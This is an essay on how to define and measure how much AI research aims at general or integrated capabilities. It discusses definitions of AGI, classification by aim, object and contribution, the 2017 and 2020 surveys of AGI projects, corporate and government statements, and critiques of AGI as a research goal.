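# How much AI research aims at general or integrated capabilities, and how to measure it

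## What counts as general or integrated AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) research projects vary widely in how much they try to do at once. One team builds a program that only finds tumours in X-ray images. Another trains a single model to translate, write code and answer questions about tax. A robotics group tries to get vision, memory, planning and movement to work together well enough to tidy a kitchen. Forecasters, funders and regulators have reasons to ask how much of the field's effort goes into each kind of work. The answer can be a twentieth or more than half without any factual error, because "general", "research" and "how much" each have several meanings.

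### Narrow, general, strong and integrated

Narrow AI means a system built for one task or a small set of related tasks, such as the tumour program, a chess engine or a spam filter. It is usually contrasted with general AI. A standard statement of the contrast comes from the 2021 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford programme that convenes a panel of experts every five years to assess the field. The report's chapter *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* describes both as goals of AI since its beginnings, with narrow AI meaning systems that excel on specific tasks and general AI meaning systems with the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence.

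Most of today's best-known AI systems fall between those two definitions. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then adapted to many uses. It isn't built for a single task, but it may not have human flexibility either. According to the release that accompanied the International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025 but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. Such a system is better called a "general-purpose model", meaning a single trained model that people use for many tasks, whatever its makers ultimately hope to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more demanding term and refers to AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do.

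Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines an AGI as a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists ten cognitive faculties and proposes comparing a system on each one with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty would be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people manage. A system with poor social cognition might therefore meet the RAND definition, which requires only "most" valuable work, but fall clearly short on one of DeepMind's ten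 faculties. Dan Hendrycks and others have proposed another definition, based on test scores.

The choice of wording changes forecasts by decades. In a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and others, cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft their text and human researchers check it, also found that people with similar training who look at the same data often disagree widely, even when they hold the definition fixed.

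"Strong AI" is the most confusing of these terms. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* for the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He used "weak AI" for the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. One program he discussed, by Roger Schank, answered questions about short stories, such as one about a man in a restaurant. The program was very narrow, but Searle could still ask whether it understood the stories. He argued that it did not, because a person who knows no Chinese could follow such a program's rules by hand and produce correct answers in Chinese without understanding a word.

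Later writers, including Ray Kurzweil, used "strong AI" to mean machines with human-level general ability. This definition concerns performance, so building such a machine would not settle Searle's question of whether it understood what it was doing. The two meanings make research harder to count, because a search for the phrase returns papers on consciousness as well as papers on broad capability.

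Integration is a separate property from generality. In an integrated system, several abilities, such as perception, memory, planning and action, work together on one task. A self-driving car has to see the road, keep track of a cyclist who has gone behind a van, predict where she will come out, choose a speed and turn the wheel. It is highly integrated but can only drive. A website that passes each request to one of five hundred separate programs, such as one for chess, one for French and one for tax returns, would be broad but not integrated, because the programs never work together. A text-only LLM is harder to classify. It answers questions on hundreds of subjects, but it can't see or handle objects and may have no memory of yesterday's conversation. Arguably, though, its language, knowledge and reasoning already work together inside the network.

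The DeepMind list divides ten faculties into eight building blocks and two composites. The building blocks are perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Burnell and colleagues add the composites, problem solving and social cognition, because a full assessment of a system also has to cover how well it combines the building blocks.

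### Aim, object and contribution

People who agree on these terms could still disagree about which research counts as general, and at least three rules are defensible. Under the aim criterion, research is general if the people doing it say they are trying to build general AI. Under the object criterion, it is general if the system it builds or studies is general-purpose, regardless of what the researchers say they are trying to do. Under the contribution criterion, it is general if its results help to build general AI, whether or not the researchers intended that.

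Four imaginary papers show how the rules come apart.

Suppose a hospital group publishes a paper on a neural network that marks tumours on lung scans. The paper doesn't qualify by its aim, which is to catch cancer earlier, or by its object, which is a network that does one task. It probably doesn't qualify by its contribution either, but nobody can be sure of that when it is published, because a method designed for one task can turn out to be useful for others. For example, in 2015 Olaf Ronneberger and two colleagues at Freiburg published U-Net, a network design for outlining cells and other structures in biomedical images. A few years later, the makers of image generators such as Stable Diffusion built their systems around a version of it.

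Another example is a paper on a method that lets LLMs produce text twice as fast on the same chips. The paper discusses electricity bills and never mentions AGI, so it doesn't qualify by aim, unless the researchers work for a company whose declared purpose is AGI and whoever is counting attributes that aim to them too. It qualifies by object, and probably by contribution, since more efficient computation leaves room for larger models or more reasoning on each question.

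The third paper presents a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, for legal reasoning by LLMs. It meets the object criterion because it studies general-purpose models, although a classification by topic would put it under law. It is hard to say whether it meets the contribution criterion, because a benchmark adds no ability by itself, but developers may use it to find and fix weaknesses.

The last case is an imaginary paper on a cognitive architecture, a fixed design for a whole mind that specifies its memories, its processes and how they interact. Soar, which Allen Newell and his colleagues began in the 1980s, is a well-known real example. The paper's stated goal is human-like general intelligence, so it counts as general by aim. It is harder to classify by object, because the design covers a whole mind but the demonstrated program may only have stacked blocks and found its way through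 a maze. Whether it counts by contribution depends on whether general AI will ever come by this route, and a supporter and a sceptic can disagree about that even if they agree on every result in the paper.

| Imaginary paper | Aim | Object | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detector | No | No | Probably not |
| Faster LLMs | Usually no | Yes | Probably |
| Legal-reasoning benchmark for LLMs | No | Yes | Unclear |
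| Cognitive architecture | Yes | By design, if not yet in practice | Disputed |

One paper in four counts as general or integrated AI research when classified by aim, and two or three in four count when classified by object. Classifying by contribution could give almost any number, depending on who judges.

AlphaGo counts as general AI research by its aim but not by its object, and it has a decent case on contribution. DeepMind, the company that built it, openly wanted to create general AI. The program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, but it could play only Go, and AI100's panel classed it as a triumph of narrow AI. Its successors relied far less on human games and Go-specific design, and eventually learned without being given the rules, but the strategies they learned for one game still applied only to that game. The case on contribution rests on the method, which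 the panel described as general even though the player it produced was not.

Classifying research by its aim is easy if people have written down their goals, but what they write changes with fashion. In the 1990s many AI researchers avoided talking about human-level machines for fear of looking like dreamers. Today a company may attract investors by talking about them. The same work could therefore count as general AI research today but not in the 1990s, because researchers described it differently.

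Classifying a paper by its object requires deciding what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues point out that a modern AI system includes a model, instructions, tools, ways of acting on its surroundings and sometimes the ability to call on other AI systems. They would evaluate all of this together, partly because developers often don't disclose how the components fit together and the components may not be separable. They acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as though a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Anyone counting papers has to make the same decision. A flight-booking assistant built on an LLM is a general-purpose model if one classifies the LLM, but a narrow product if one classifies the whole assistant. Many current papers describe systems like this.

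Contribution to general AI is the hardest criterion to apply, because a judge needs a theory of how people will eventually build general AI and can't test that theory until such AI exists.

### Units and denominators

Someone who has picked a criterion must also choose what to count. Papers are the easiest, because databases already list them. But a paper that took two students a summer counts the same as one that took two hundred engineers a year, and companies don't have to publish their research. Counting people better reflects where careers and attention go, but it requires deciding how to count a professor who spends one day a week on LLMs. Spending shows what institutions will pay for, though a company's AI budget may mix research with the cost of serving customers. Computing power, the amount of calculation that chips carry out for a project, is a good measure of large training runs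 but a very poor measure of theoretical work, which uses almost none.

Each of these needs a denominator, the total that the share is part of. "Forty per cent of AI research" might mean forty per cent of the papers at one machine-learning conference, or of all the papers that a database files under AI, including robotics and image recognition. It might also mean forty per cent of university staff, or of everyone with "machine learning" in their job title. The numerator and denominator also have to use the same unit and cover the same places and years. This rule is easy to break, for instance by comparing the spending of a few American companies with a worldwide count of researchers.

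The share of AI research that counts as general depends on the definition and on whether we count researchers or money. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and $100 million in funding. Forty of the researchers study general-purpose models, and five of those forty say they aim at AGI. Those five hold $60 million of the funding. The general share is 40% if we count everyone who studies general-purpose models, 5% if we count only those who aim at AGI, and 60% if we count the funding held by those five.

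- By people and aim, it is 5 out of 100, or 5%.
- By people and object, it is 40 out of 100, or 40%.
- By money and aim, it is $60 million out of $100 million, or 60%.

All three figures are correct. The first and last differ because each of the five has $12 million to work with, while the other 95 average about $420,000. If the invented field also included another 100 people who adapt narrow AI for banks and hospitals, with another $100 million, the shares would drop to 2.5%, 20% and 30%, even though the original researchers' work hadn't changed.

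Three criteria and four units already allow twelve different shares for one field in one year, before anyone starts to argue about the denominator.

### Why forecasters ask

Much of the interest in these shares comes from people trying to predict when general AI will arrive. They can extrapolate from the progress of AI as a whole only if the work behind that progress contributes to general AI. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a field puts in 100 units of effort a year and 10 of them help towards general AI. The field then doubles to 200, but all of the growth goes into better tumour detectors and spam filters that don't help towards general AI. Effort towards general AI is still 10, so a forecaster who extrapolated from total effort would expect general AI too soon.

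If only a small share of researchers, say 5%, said they aim at AGI, that would not show that AGI is a long way off, because narrow work can also contribute a great deal to it. A group at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, in 2017 and tested it mainly on English-German and English-French translation. By 2021, AI100's panel regarded transformers as a promising tool for more general systems because they could handle text, images and protein structures. Judged by its aim, the 2017 paper would have looked like a contribution to machine translation, but it is hard to name a paper that has mattered more to general-purpose models.

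Forecasters need to know the contribution share, which nobody can observe directly. Some forecasting methods rely on an assumption about it instead. Sarma and colleagues describe models that project from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computation used to train AI systems. The central estimates for AGI from these models, and from prediction markets, fall in the 2030s. Anyone who uses such a model is in effect assuming that large training runs are the work that matters, and that the number of people writing papers about something else hardly does. That assumption may be right, and Sarma and colleagues themselves see some predictive value in trends in computing and in where investors put their money. But someone who thinks general AI needs ideas from outside the large laboratories has reason to reject it.

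### How the field's goals changed

AI began with general ambitions. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could, in principle, be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in two months. But the proposal also divided the subject into separate topics, including language, neural networks, abstraction and self-improvement. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

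By the early 1970s, funders had noticed the field's slow progress and were pressing for useful results. Researchers turned to subproblems, and by the 1990s the field had won commercial success and academic respectability with work such as speech recognition, where teams could show improvement from year to year and companies could sell the results. Many of these researchers still hoped that the pieces would one day fit together. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that bottom-up work on practical competence in the real world would eventually meet traditional top-down work on reasoning. In 1990, Stevan Harnad thought this hope was misplaced, because symbols with no connection to the senses would never gain meaning that way. They disagreed about whether narrow research contributes to general AI, and if Moravec was right, much of it did.

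Some of the field's founders and senior figures were unhappy with where this had led, much as Newell had been in 1973 with piecemeal research in psychology. Nils Nilsson, a former president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, urged his colleagues in 1995 to return to the field's original goal. In 2005 he proposed measuring progress by the share of paid human jobs a machine could do. He wanted researchers to work towards this with general systems able to learn any of those jobs, rather than with a special-purpose program for each. The economic definition of AGI in the RAND review closely resembles that test. McCarthy complained in 2007 that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many people to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that excluded human-level AI by leaving the difficult parts of the task to humans.

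Burnell and colleagues trace "AGI", a newer name for an older ambition, to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg came up with the term independently in 2001, for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. (Legg is one of Burnell's co-authors, so this part of the history is partly his own testimony.) The book's definition included requirements that Gubrud's did not, such as a reasonable degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created. Once the term existed, researchers could apply it to themselves, which allowed surveys in 2017 and 2020 to list AGI projects.

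In September 2021 the AI100 panel wrote that "all of today's state-of-the-art AI applications are examples of narrow AI". The claim is about applications, though people sometimes read it as a verdict on AI research. In the same sentence the panel added that many researchers were pursuing more general systems, but it didn't give a number. Even for applications, the claim depended on a strict definition of "general". The chapter describes transformer language models that, once trained, could reach state-of-the-art results on difficult tasks either immediately or after a little retraining. The panel classified these results task by task as narrow AI, but it could equally have considered the shared model that produced them. OpenAI's GPT-3, which outside developers had been able to use since 2020, would already attempt a wide range of tasks from a written instruction. It fell well short of the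 panel's standard of human flexibility, but it was a general-purpose model.

Systems in that middle category are now widely used, so the 2021 sentence no longer describes the most advanced applications. AI100 returns to the same questions every five years, and *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the 2026 panel, as saying that powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to "an everyday reality" since 2021. By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the International AI Safety Report's release. Wooldridge's remark doesn't mean that general AI as defined in 2021 has arrived, since "general-purpose" is the weaker term, and usage figures don't measure what researchers work on.

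Constantin reports that the 2026 panel credited the main advances between 2021 and 2026 to scaling, which means building AI with ever more data and computing power. In the panel's view, new high-quality data is now running short, and computing for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. If the panel is right about the past, people who designed chips and ran data centres contributed a great deal to general-purpose AI in those five years, and most of them would never appear in a count of AI papers.

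## Projects that say they are building general AI

The most direct way to find research on general AI is to look for people who say they are doing it. Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, published a survey of such projects in 2017 and updated it with two colleagues in 2020. Nobody seems to have published a comparable list since, so these two surveys are still the best available count under something like the aim criterion. But they predate ChatGPT, and several of the projects they describe no longer exist.

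### The 2017 and 2020 surveys

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute places in 30 countries. Baum went through 11 technical review papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the AGI conference and two online lists. He also searched Google and Google Scholar by keyword and added projects he already knew about. This method is good at finding academics who publish on AGI, but much more likely to miss a start-up that has a website and no papers.

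Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, kept the first survey's sources and added three: Crunchbase, a company database; GitHub, a code-sharing site; and suggestions from the first survey's readers. They found 72 active projects in 37 countries. The country count overstates how widely the projects were spread, because it includes every country where a project had a formal partner, and the Human Brain Project alone was present in 19. The projects were based in only 23 countries, and 32 of the 72 were in the United States.

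A project counted as active in 2020 if it had made any visible update between 2018 and 2020, such as a research paper, a blog post or a change to a website. The update didn't have to show progress, since a team might be doing its research in private. Projects that closed during those three years also stayed on the list, including Uber AI Labs, which Uber announced in May 2020 that it was shutting. The count of 72 therefore includes every listed project that was operating at some point in the three years, and is probably a bit higher than the number operating on any given day.

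Fitzgerald and colleagues included a project if it called itself an AGI project or was doing research towards something regarded as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). They treated brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a biological brain in a computer, as a kind of AGI. They also included academic cognitive architectures such as Soar, but excluded groups that worked only on safety, hardware or basic neuroscience.

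Using the word was not enough. Fitzgerald and colleagues kept a separate list of 39 entries that claimed some focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. On GitHub they found a checkers program, several chatbots and a small library for handling dates and times, all tagged as AGI. On Crunchbase they found an investment platform that advertised "Artificial General Intelligence" and had a dead website. They suspected that some of these people were using the term to turn up in more searches, though they allowed that a few might be doing real AGI research out of sight. A census that took everybody at their word would have reached 111, with more than a third of the total having almost nothing to show. (Some of the 39 are only reading lists, whose owners never claimed to be building anything.)

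Most of the 60% increase in projects, from 45 in 2017 to 72 in 2020, came from a wider search. Fitzgerald and colleagues worked out how many projects their search would have found in 2017. They started with Baum's original 45 and added 25 that he had missed, of which 24 were still active in 2020 and one had stopped. Of the resulting 70 projects, 13 were inactive by 2020 and 57 were still active. Another 15 had started, bringing the 2020 total to 72, two more than the revised count for 2017.

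Of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 list, 26 were found only through Crunchbase, GitHub or readers' suggestions. With the 2017 methods alone, the second survey would have found 33 old projects and 13 new ones, a total of 46, compared with 45 in 2017.

Comparing the 2017 and 2020 totals slightly understates growth, because six of the 70 projects credited to 2017 had no public presence at the time. Their websites went up later and gave an earlier starting date. The 2020 total can't include projects like these, because nobody could see them yet. Without the six, the number of visible projects rose from 64 to 72, or about 12%, which is still far below 60%.

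The wider search also changed the recorded balance between academic and company projects. Among Baum's original 45 projects, 20 were at least partly academic and 11 were in private companies. In the corrected list for the same year, 21 were academic and 32 were in private companies. Because both counts cover the same year, the difference reflects the wider search, which added 14 projects from Crunchbase, a database of companies. By 2020 the field itself had changed somewhat, with 15 academic projects and 39 in private companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues attributed the academic decline mainly to project leaders retiring or moving to other work. They were less sure why the number of company projects rose. Long-term AGI research might have begun to bring in short-term profits, or the rise might just reflect growing interest in AI as a whole.

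### Size

A count of projects gives a hobby project the same weight as a large laboratory. Projects on the 2020 list ranged in size from less than one full-time worker to more than 100. Thirty of the 72 had about five people or fewer, and another 23 had between five and fifteen.

Fitzgerald and colleagues put four projects in their top category: DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. The last two were academic projects in Lausanne, begun by the neuroscientist Henry Markram to simulate brains. Many neuroscientists would have been surprised to be listed as AGI developers. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain at the end of 2024. DeepMind and OpenAI are now vastly larger than they were when the list was made.

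The size categories give only a rough estimate of staffing, because they also took account of funding and publications. If we put each of the 68 smaller projects in the middle of its staffing band, they employed about 680 people in total. If the four largest had only 100 people each, they made up under 6% of the projects but about 37% of the staff. The 39 newly found projects were nearly all small, so although Baum's first survey had missed about a third of the projects active in 2017, it had missed a much smaller share of the people.

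### Two weak points

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, underlies almost every well-known AI system of the past decade, including LLMs. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They did this because there was too much deep learning research to go through project by project, and including it all would have swamped everything else.

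The first reason is reasonable. The second shows how much the total of 72 depends on where they drew this line. They knew that deep learning already showed some generality, and that some researchers expected it to lead to AGI while others thought it was a dead end. The object criterion would count a laboratory training a broad language model in 2020 even if it never mentioned AGI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues did not hold every project to the same test. They acknowledge that some projects on their list don't call themselves AGI projects, and were included because they had the potential to become AGI or contribute to it. A cognitive architecture could therefore qualify by its expected contribution, while a deep learning group had to state that it was aiming for AGI. I think a survey of aims could reasonably require such a statement if it required one from every project.

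A list of projects that say they are building general AI could miss groups that contribute to it in other ways. Fitzgerald and colleagues' list of 72 could include a one-person GitHub project, but it leaves out Google Brain because they judged that Google Brain focused on narrow AI, despite some AGI work with DeepMind. Several of the inventors of the transformer worked at Google Brain, which arguably did more than any other group to make general-purpose models possible.

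The other weak point is the lack of a denominator. Neither survey counted AI projects as a whole, sampled them, or estimated their number. Seventy-two projects would be 10% of a field with 720 and 0.1% of a field with 72,000. Both surveys start from the claim that most AI research and development is narrow. Under the aim criterion that was very probably true in 2017 and 2020, but the surveys are not evidence that general AI is a small fraction of the field, because they assumed it.

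Other gaps raise or lower the count by smaller amounts. Fitzgerald and colleagues relied on public information and searched mainly in English, so they called their total a lower bound. They also said that their decisions were matters of interpretation and that other researchers might decide differently. For example, they left out the software company Salesforce because they found no sign that its AI group was trying to build AGI, although its chief scientist reportedly hoped to.

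### What companies say now

The 2020 researchers carefully searched seven large technology companies and found no AGI project at any of them, but a new census would have to add two of the seven, Amazon and Alibaba. By 2025 Amazon had an "AGI research lab", whose head, David Luan, is quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that AGI was the company's primary objective.

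Nobody seems to have counted these projects using published rules. Commercial databases give totals, but they differ widely. StartUs Insights' *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Market Report 2025* (2025) gives over 520 AGI companies, including 370 start-ups, while Seedtable's *6 Best Artificial General Intelligence Startups to Watch in 2026* gives six start-ups, with $71.4 billion of funding between them. A few months of change can't explain a roughly sixtyfold gap in the number of start-ups, so the two firms must be using the label for different things.

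*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) noted that company leaders were becoming more open about their goal of building AGI. OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's definition requires only that AI be at least as capable as humans, but it covers most cognitive tasks, not just economically valuable work. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that such definitions don't specify whether the human in the comparison is the best at each task, an average person, or someone picked at random.

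Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, describes AGI as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks, which is stricter than either of the previous definitions. Fletcher and Khan interpret Microsoft as treating AGI as a step towards a further goal. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", though his description leans towards systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. The project would therefore count as the most general kind of AI research if classified by its slogan, but part of it might count as narrow AI if classified by its plans.

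Meta has also changed its wording. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that the company's long-term vision was to build general intelligence, and by July 2025 he was writing about "personal superintelligence" for everyone. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said the goal was a good AGI whose purpose would be to understand the universe. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it is trying to unravel the mystery of AGI, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that AGI is the company's aim.

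Anthropic is harder to classify. The campaign website Keep the Future Human lists it among the companies that have explicitly stated an intention to develop AGI, but the same entry notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term and had not explicitly said that he wanted to build it. He prefers "powerful AI", which he uses for something many people would call AGI. According to Fletcher and Khan, his co-founder Ben Mann prefers "transformative AI" and has proposed a test for it. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and transformative AI has arrived once agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. A keyword search for "AGI" could miss statements that use these other terms, even though Mann's threshold is very similar in spirit to OpenAI's definition of AGI.

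Newer companies cover the same range. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever and two others founded in 2024, announced that it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab announced a more modest goal in 2025, to make AI systems better understood, easier to customise and more generally capable. Both would count as general by object if they train general-purpose models. By aim, Safe Superintelligence clearly counts as general, but Thinking Machines Lab could be classified either way.

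OpenAI also has a more specific target than AGI. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it repeats its aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and claims to have reached an earlier milestone, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. An AI researcher is one occupation, so the target is defined more narrowly than AGI. But the job involves mathematics, programming, planning experiments and writing up the results, and a system that did it well might speed up work on everything else. That possible contribution is a better reason to call the target general than its definition is.

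### What governments say

In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project to build AGI. Two of the 72 projects were wholly within a government, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Nine had some military connection, mostly because a military agency had paid for basic research. Government announcements about AI seemed to mainly concern narrow AI. The clearest exception was the European Commission's support for the Human Brain Project, which it hoped might help revive the European economy.

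American policy has since moved closer to AGI without quite adopting it as a goal. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead concentrated on removing regulation, building data centres and power supplies, spreading AI through government and industry, and exporting American technology. The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. These two programmes may well help the companies that are trying to build AGI, but their goals concern infrastructure and uses of AI.

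China's main programme is also about applications. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI throughout science, manufacturing, consumer goods, public services and government, and sets targets for how widely people and firms should use it by 2027 and 2030. General AI appears elsewhere in Chinese policy. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators usually render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would have been a natural reading a few months after ChatGPT's release. Whether to count the statement therefore depends on the translation.

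The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence began work in 2020 with support from the city government, and it is not on the GCRI list. So Chinese public money supports at least one organisation that says it is building general AI, even though the national programme is mostly about putting existing AI to use.

### Research aims or marketing?

If projects say they are building general AI mostly as advertising, counting those statements won't show how much research has that aim. Fortune (2025) reported that many in the field saw company leaders' claims about imminent AGI as marketing spin that helped justify hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) described AGI as a former fringe idea that had become a rallying cry, guiding research plans as well as marketing and policy debates.

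*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the most developed version of the suspicion that claims to be building general AI are hype. Ordinary technology hype raises expectations for a short time, until the product arrives or people lose interest. "Deep hype" lasts longer because it promises a transformed civilisation at some vague future date, which nobody can check now. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts this with insulin, where everyone knows what the product is supposed to do and a failure would be obvious. When a technology has no clear definition, investors with different hopes can all back it, and its promoters can change what they promise after a disappointment. This pattern suits venture capitalists, who fund companies long before they make a profit and need a few of them to become enormous.

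I think this explains a good deal about how people talk about AGI, but it is a theoretical argument based on statements by AGI's promoters, and it does not show that research is absent. According to the same argument, hype directs money and effort and can help bring a technology into being. A company that raises billions by promising AGI and spends the money on training general-purpose models is doing general research by the object criterion, even if its chief executive doesn't believe the promise.

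Some of the promises can be checked because they include dates. Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and OpenAI's target is March 2028. The problem with OpenAI's target is who will judge whether the company has met it, since OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it declared the intern milestone reached.

Financial interests can also influence how people define AGI. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's later technology once AGI arrived, which gave it a reason to want a demanding definition. Musk, who was suing OpenAI, claimed that GPT-4 had already reached a form of AGI. Fletcher and Khan suspect that contractual thresholds like the $100 billion one reward delay and vagueness, and they regard the companies' definitions in general as political instruments.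 We can't correct for these interests simply by discounting claims that AGI has arrived, because some of these people gain from denying it.

Of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, 45 were in for-profit companies, but only three projects gave profit as a goal. Many more said they aimed to benefit humanity. Three of the corporate projects explicitly rejected profit as a goal, perhaps sincerely, but the others seem to have published only some of their aims.

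The strength of a claim to be building general AI, as evidence, depends largely on the effort behind it. Adding an AGI tag to a chatbot on GitHub takes seconds, and the 39 nearly empty entries suggest that such tags are very weak evidence. Naming a laboratory after AGI takes a bit more effort. Hiring hundreds of people to train systems that attempt almost any written task is much better evidence, but at that point the evidence comes from the systems themselves, and the claim mostly adds information about what the company hopes to do next.

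This makes changes over time especially hard to interpret. Amazon had no visible AGI project in 2020 and had an AGI laboratory in 2025. Its research had probably changed, and the name had probably also become respectable, but a count of stated aims can't separate the two effects.

### Should AGI be the goal?

Some researchers object to the aim itself. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by 16 researchers at universities, non-profits and companies including Google, argues that the goal makes it harder for the field to choose its work well. It describes six "traps", most of which are old problems that it says AGI talk makes worse.

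Their first complaint is that a shared word creates an illusion of agreement. The GCRI surveys count the people simulating a brain in Lausanne, the Soar group in Michigan and OpenAI as all pursuing AGI, yet success for one of them might look like failure to another. The surveys' total therefore measures how many projects use a similar vocabulary, which may not be the size of a research programme.

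The second complaint is that vague goals lead to bad science. If nobody has defined "general intelligence" or "imagination", a team can run an experiment and then decide that the result supports the claim. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a model described as showing signs of imagination because it could link particular objects to a wider visual scene. A psychologist would want to know whether that is related to what people do when they imagine. They also think such terms encourage researchers to present open-ended exploration as though it had confirmed a hypothesis.

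"Generality debt" is their name for using a system's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. They find eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and its performance on material it never saw in training. A team that promises generality without choosing one of these has put off the hard decision about what its system should do. The system is also harder to test. An engineer can test a bridge under its normal load, but normal conditions are difficult to define for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

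The remaining traps concern who chooses the goals and why. Definitions of intelligence include judgements about which abilities matter, although people often present these definitions as purely technical. Luck or money can also influence which goals researchers pursue. Deep learning came back in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available, and researchers pursue top benchmark scores because these help their careers. Finally, the emphasis on enormous computing power leaves most universities, most other disciplines and most of the people affected with little say in the goals.

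Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing AGI with specific goals, pursuing a variety of goals and methods instead of one, and including a wider range of people in choosing them. Following these recommendations would, among other things, spread computing power more evenly across different kinds of AI research.

One reply, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider themselves, is to keep AGI as the goal and define it better. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in 2023, proposing levels of AGI based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars. Because the scheme treats AGI as a series of stages, people can agree on a system's current level even if they disagree about the end goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work reduces some of the problems, and that they can't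 rule out a version of AGI that avoids them.

They still reject AGI as a goal for three reasons. First, people often favor the goal because it would unify the field, but these critics don't think the field should be unified. Second, the term has acquired so much cultural baggage that, in their view, careful definitions won't stop people from projecting utopias and catastrophes onto it. Third, pursuing a kind of machine can make researchers forget the people it is meant to help. If the field must have one goal, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings.

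That last suggestion seems to me the weakest part of the paper. "Benefit human beings" is at least as vague as "build AGI", people disagree about it at least as much, and AGI companies have favoured the phrase for years. It would not meet the paper's own standard that goals be specific. The paper also gives better evidence that the problems exist than that the idea of AGI contributes to them. Researchers were chasing benchmark scores on narrow tasks such as image recognition well before AGI was fashionable, and the paper supports its claim that AGI talk makes matters worse mainly with examples and citations. It doesn't compare groups that use the idea with groups that don't.

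Defenders of the goal can also cite Nilsson's and McCarthy's complaints that the field had settled for specific, fundable problems. Specific goals are easier to test, but funders tend to choose ones that will produce results soon. A few ambitious groups with a badly defined goal might find things that many well-defined projects would miss. But this is an argument for having some people aim at AGI, which is compatible with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' call for many goals. The two sides disagree most about whether AGI should be the goal of the whole field and receive most of its computing power.

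## Systems that combine several abilities

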